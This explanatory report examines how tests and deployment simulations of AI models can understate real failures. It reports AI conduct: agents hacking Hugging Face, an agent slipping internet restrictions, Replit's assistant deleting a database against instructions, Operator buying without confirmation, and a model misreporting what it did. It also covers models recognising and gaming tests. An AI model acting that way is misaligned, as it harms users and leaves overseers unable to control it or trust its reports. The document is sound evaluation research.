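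The replay tested the safeguards against problems that OpenAI already knew about, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. Without the number of runs, a reader can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from that report.

Some incidents happened during testing or training. Hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents, working on a cybersecurity test, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. On 20 September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.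 A test used to decide whether to release a model comes too late to prevent such harm, so containment and monitoring are also needed during the test.

### Replit, Operator and New York City's chatbot

Rabanser and colleagues begin their paper on reliability with three other failures. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A chatbot run by New York City's government gave businesses illegal advice.

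Rabanser and colleagues say internal assessments had found all three systems capable, but they cite no test result for any of them. The cases are therefore evidence of failures in use but not of misleading averages. To show that an average had misled someone, the paper would need to include the average score, the tasks it covered and some sign that the developer or the customer had relied on it.

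Even a test designed to measure harm could make a rare deletion look minor. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as

safety = 1 − (share of runs that break a rule) × (average severity of those runs)

where severity is 0.25 for a low-severity breach, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent that deletes a database in one run per 1,000 and otherwise behaves well would score 0.999. So would an agent that commits a minor breach in four runs per 1,000. Such risks are why Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score.

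### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. Mint reports that the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

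The model had improved in other respects. It was better at completing difficult tasks without help and less likely to give up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making it persistent enough to be useful. Suppose OpenAI had combined all its tests into one score, and the new model had gained six points on task completion but lost two on honesty and two on staying within limits. With equal weights, its average would have gone up. OpenAI looked at the results separately, so the gains couldn't cancel out the losses.

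OpenAI had decided differently about GPT-4o in 2025, although both models had encouraging results along with warning signs. The warning about GPT-4o was a vague impression, whereas the one in 2026 came from tests of the behaviour itself. Incidents earlier that summer had also shown what an overly persistent agent could do, which may have made OpenAI quicker to act on the warning.

The published accounts don't include the test scores, so outsiders can't judge how much worse the model was or whether random variation could explain part of the difference. They also can't know what it would have done in public use. Jain says in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. But the July incidents involved a model in internal use, which a decision about public release doesn't control.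 OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a long enough test of the right behaviour can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised a test. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test or real use. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it does what people want). They also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how others will check or score its work.

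| Source of the conversations | Separate copy calls it a test | Model writes that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Tests of scheming check whether a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, and tests of reward hacking check whether it exploits flaws in how they score its work. For the scheming tests, a reader could take the recognition rate to be almost 100% or about 27%. Suppose that the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, then

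measured failure rate = (1 − r) × failure rate when it recognises nothing

The true rate is about 1.4 times the measured rate if r is 26.8%, and 10,000 times the measured rate if r is 99.99%. The correction therefore depends almost entirely on which kind of recognition affects behaviour.

There are good reasons to doubt the larger figure. The separate copy answered a direct question and relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style wording. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during the task. Recognition also matters less for a mathematics problem, since the model has little reason to solve it differently in a test.

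The smaller figure could be too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Williams and colleagues also found that recognition and metagaming were more likely to affect the model's decisions in alignment tests than in replayed user conversations. This suggests the problem is real in the tests where it matters most, but doesn't show how large the effect is.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared how 11 models ranked on ordinary user conversations with how they ranked on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. This is some indirect evidence that the models did not behave much better in artificial tests. If they had, and some had improved more than others, the rankings would probably have agreed less.

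But the rankings would also agree if every model failed ten times as often in use as in Petri. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that the rankings may agree because common, less serious failures determine much of a model's score in both methods. If so, the agreement would provide little information about rare and dangerous behaviour. They leave open which explanation is right.

### Replaying users' conversations

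Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real conversations. This is the approach in OpenAI's deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues evaluated on four releases in the GPT-5 series:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
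4. Use a model as judge to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and to measure the rates of known kinds.
5. After the release, measure the same rates in real use and compare them with the forecasts.

GPT-5.2 showed about as little sign of recognising a test in these simulations as in real use. For example, the separate copy labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

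The forecasts of rates in use were informative but uneven. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. They also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which covers only disallowed content. In 13 cases, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts predicted it in 7, about as many as chance would.

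Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one was far too low. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across the models and categories, forecasts based on recent conversations were off by an average factor of only 1.75, so a reader who saw only that average would not know that one forecast had missed by so much.

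Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that if the software had matched perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since replaced the part they suspect, but they don't yet have results from the new version to confirm the estimate.

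They also compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, so their main prediction, which they had registered in advance, failed. Many rates had barely changed, which made the baseline hard to beat. Where a rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories. Accurate forecasts would be more useful to a developer in those cases, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

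The simulation also misses some of the failures described above. It generates only one new answer per conversation, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones, so it may miss problems that the new model would cause gradually over 50 messages. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. They also excluded business customers, users' file attachments and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

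Like any test of limited size, the simulation can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest fixing this with importance sampling, but have not yet added it.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools affect the outside world. Letting an untested model repeat an employee's work on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies. They gave this simulating model a copy of the original code, records of earlier replies and read-only access to some services. A judge was then shown a real run and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the judge chose the simulated run only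 11.6% of the time.

A convincing simulation can still give an inaccurate forecast, because it might lack the rare replies that provoke a failure. When the team used the same model in simulated and real runs, though, most kinds of misbehaviour occurred at similar rates in both.

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, even with conversations two to three years old. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. WildChat conversations are mostly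 short, and about two thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages.

Any method based on past conversations will also miss uses that don't exist yet. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes looking for new failures after release by having a model analyse how users react to its answers. A user who complains or corrects the model may reveal a problem that no test category covers. This would work poorly for failures that users never notice or that they enjoy, as many enjoyed the flattering version of GPT-4o.
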